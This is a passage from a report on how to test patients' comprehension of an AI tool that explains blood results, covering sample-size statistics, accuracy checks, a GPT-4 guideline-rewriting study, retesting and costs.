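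With 60 texts and 10 readers each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 600 readers give an effective sample size of 600 ÷ 1.9, or about 316. With 10 texts and 60 readers each, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, and the effective sample size falls to about 87.

The formula for the lower confidence limit that applies to drug labels then gives different verdicts. If 94 percent answer correctly:

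60 texts: 0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 316) = 91.4 percent

10 texts: 0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 87) = 89.0 percent

Only the first design meets a 90 percent target, although both have the same number of readers and the same share of correct answers. The table shows how much meeting the target depends on the assumed correlation.

| Correlation (ρ) | 60 texts, 10 readers each: independent readers | Lower limit (%) | 10 texts, 60 readers each: independent readers | Lower limit (%) |
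|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 92.1 | 600 | 92.1 |
| 0.05 | 414 | 91.7 | 152 | 90.2 |
| 0.1 | 316 | 91.4 | 87 | 89.0 |
| 0.2 | 214 | 90.8 | 47 | 87.2 |

Recruiting more readers cannot make up for having too few texts. The equivalent number of independent readers never exceeds the number of texts divided by ρ, however many people take part. With 10 texts and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 100, but a tool with 94 percent correct answers needs about 136 to clear a 90 percent target.

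Under the 60-text design, whether a tool passes still depends heavily on chance. A tool whose true rate is 94 percent needs about 390 independent readers for an 80 percent chance of passing, as a drug label does. The company could reach that chance with 75 texts per severity group and 750 readers, or with the original 60 texts and 1,020 readers. Adding texts is usually cheaper, although clinicians have to write an answer key for each one.

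By the same calculation, the 240 readers with low literacy, four per text, count as about 185 independent readers. If 94 percent of their answers are correct, the lower confidence limit is above 90 percent. The 120 second-language readers count as about 109, and the same score would give a lower limit of 89.5 percent. The company should publish this group's score, but it would need to test more second-language readers to set a separate 90 percent target for them.

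Once the results are in, the company should calculate the confidence interval from the observed variation in the 60 texts' scores rather than from the assumed 0.1.

### A separate check for accuracy

Sixty texts are enough to judge how clearly the tool usually writes, but too few to find rare errors. If 0.9 percent of texts contain a serious error, as in the pooled studies of scan reports, the chance that 60 texts contain none is 0.991⁶⁰, or about 58 percent. For all 180 texts, the chance is still about 20 percent. If clinicians find no errors in 60 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

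Clinicians should therefore check a larger sample for serious errors, which needs no lay readers. At that rate, they could expect to find about nine in 1,000 texts. Finding nine would put the true rate between about 4 and 17 per 1,000. That range is imprecise, but it would distinguish a tool with a few errors per 1,000 from one with 40, the rate of severe factual errors in the Munich trial.

Faulty texts should also stay in the comprehension test, because patients would receive them too.

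### Turning readers' mistakes into instructions

A leaflet writer can correct a sentence that readers misunderstood, but the maker of an AI tool has to change the tool's instructions or insert fixed wording, without being sure that later texts will improve. A project on injectable medicines in the UK's National Health Service shows what can go wrong.

NHS nurses look up how to prepare and give injections in an online reference, the Injectable Medicines Guide. *User Testing to Improve Retrieval and Comprehension of Information in Guidelines* found that many practicing nurses could not find or understand important points in it. After each of three rounds of interviews with ten nurses, researchers revised the page on voriconazole, a high-risk medicine that takes several steps to prepare.

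In a later randomized simulation, 273 nurses gave the drug to a manikin arm on their own wards. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* (Jones, Franklin and colleagues, 2021) reports that 48 percent of nurses with the tested page made no error related to the guide, compared with 20 percent of those with the existing page. Nurses also worked faster with the tested page, according to *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*. This is unusually direct evidence that user testing can change what readers do, though these readers were professionals following step-by-step instructions, not patients at home.

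In 2020 the guide's editors turned the lessons into writing advice, and authors revised more than 300 pages by hand without testing the revisions on nurses. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 of the original pages using instructions based on the same lessons. Three pharmacists compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one pharmacist noticed an omission in 20 percent of the subsections and a change of meaning in 12 percent. In one case "hypotension" (low blood pressure) had become "hypertension" (high blood pressure).

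Some of these faults came from the instructions. The team had misread one of the earlier findings and told GPT-4 to remove the sizes of infusion bags, which caused half of the 12 comments about omissions in the sections on dilution. The team also told GPT-4 to keep each new text above 0.9 on a standard score of similarity to the original. GPT-4 cannot calculate that score, and three of the 20 pages scored below 0.9. Jones recommends using ordinary software for such checks, for example to confirm that every medicine is still on the page.

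The rewriting also achieved little of the benefit of user testing. The voriconazole page had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.5 in the original, 10.3 in GPT-4's version and 7.9 in the user-tested version. No nurse worked from the AI versions, so their effect on understanding or errors is unknown.

In their commentary *Beyond GPT-4*, Nelson and Wright (2026) object that GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and that newer systems can have one model edit and another check for omissions. They are probably right that current models would omit less. But a better model would also follow a mistaken instruction more faithfully, and Nelson and Wright consider testing with users essential.

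The maker of the blood-result tool needs more than one clinician for the accuracy check, because 36 of the 55 faults were each noticed by only one of the three pharmacists. After every change to the instructions, the company also needs to test new texts, based on results it did not use for tuning, with new readers.

Early rounds can be small, because ten people who each read different texts will show whether the same mistake recurs. The company should run the main test only when it expects to pass, and publish every attempt. A tool whose true rate is exactly 90 percent has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a single attempt by luck, but a 22 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

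### When to test again

Jones and colleagues assumed that a tested page would need no further testing unless practice or training changed. That is reasonable for a fixed page but not for the AI tool. The company can keep 1,000 past results to compare each new version with the old one.

| Change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | Compares the old and new texts, and runs a short reader test if key messages are missing or differ in meaning |
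| New layout | Short reader test |
| New language model | Compares the texts, repeats the accuracy check and runs a short reader test |
| New type of result, new language or new group of patients | Full test for that type, language or group |
| Patients' answers in live use fall below the target | Withdraws the affected explanations, fixes the fault and runs a full test |

A short test could use 20 texts and 100 readers per severity group, with five readers per text. Because readers share texts, the 100 count as only about 71 independent readers, too few to show that a tool with 94 percent correct clears a 90 percent target. But the company could run the full test whenever fewer than 88 of the 100 answer correctly. This rule would trigger the full test more than nine times in ten if understanding had dropped to 80 percent, and rarely if it were still 94 percent.

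### Automated readers between human tests

Software can test far more texts than people can. Tai-Seale and colleagues report that Epic now tests its portal assistant in thousands of simulated conversations with invented patients who differ in age and literacy. An AI grader scores the answers for quality and safety, and people audit the grader from time to time.

Scores from simulated users tend to be too high to count toward the target. Automated readers can still compare two versions of the instructions or check all 1,000 stored results overnight for a missing "get care today" message.

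The company can use the human test to find out how far to trust automated readers. The test produces scores for 180 texts, and an automated reader can answer the same questions about the same texts. If it also gives wrong answers on the texts that people misread, it is useful for detecting that kind of mistake. If it answers everything correctly, it has too much background knowledge to show where people go wrong. Ten readers per text give only a rough score, so the company should look for a pattern across many texts.

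### Checks on live use

After release, the portal can ask a small share of patients one comprehension question. In live use each text has only one reader, so there is no design effect. If 94 percent of 400 patients answer correctly in a month, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. That margin does not account for bias from confused patients skipping the question.

Patients with urgent results need to contact a clinic immediately, so the portal should not quiz them. The hospital can instead check whether they contacted one and phone those who didn't.

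Clinicians should also keep reading a random sample of explanations. At an error rate of 0.9 percent, a sample of 100 has about a 40 percent chance of containing no serious errors, so one month without any proves little, and the hospital should combine results over a year. It also needs to store every explanation with its software version so that staff can trace complaints to their cause.

US drug rules offer a model for reporting failures. A company that sells a nonprescription drug with an extra condition, such as screening questions, must report failures of that condition and keep the records for ten years. FDA's economic analysis of the rule, *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, puts the average cost of a report at about $589. Such reports cover only failures that someone notices, so the portal's question is also needed.

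### What testing costs

Jones and colleagues put the cost of user testing the voriconazole page at £6,317 in 2018 prices, which covered four pilot interviews and three rounds of ten. The interviews lasted 20 to 29 minutes on average, but analyzing each one took 50 to 94 minutes. Including revisions to the page, the work took a pharmacist about 59 hours. Their model predicted savings of about £241,000 over five years across 121 NHS organizations, mostly from fewer medication errors, though it relied on the simulation and on rough estimates of harm. One of the researchers, Raynor, co-founded a user-testing company.

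Larger studies cost more. When FDA proposed a standard information sheet for prescription medicines, it estimated that testing one sheet with focus groups would cost $107,580. Requiring this for every reference product would have raised the rule's total cost from about $25 million to $68 million a year. FDA listed the requirement as an alternative to its proposal and said it had no data on the added benefit of testing.

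FDA estimates core development costs of about $31 million for a whole nonprescription drug application, but it does not say how much of this goes to comprehension studies. It says actual-use studies usually take three to six months.

Based on the NHS figures, the 900 interviews for the blood-result tool would cost roughly £111,000 in 2018 prices, if each took as long as those in the third round and the rates for staff, transcription and participants were the same. Recruitment and literacy screening would add to that. If three clinicians each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 texts, the accuracy check would take 150 hours and cost almost £10,000 at the pharmacist's rate.

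The total is about £121,000, or roughly $160,000 at 2018 exchange rates. That is about one and a half times FDA's estimate for a single information sheet, but it covers a tool that could explain results for millions of patients. A company like Epic could easily afford it, but it would be a large expense for a start-up or a hospital that builds its own tool. Short tests would cost about £12,000 each at the same rates, so a company that changes its model every few months would soon spend more on retesting than on the original interviews.
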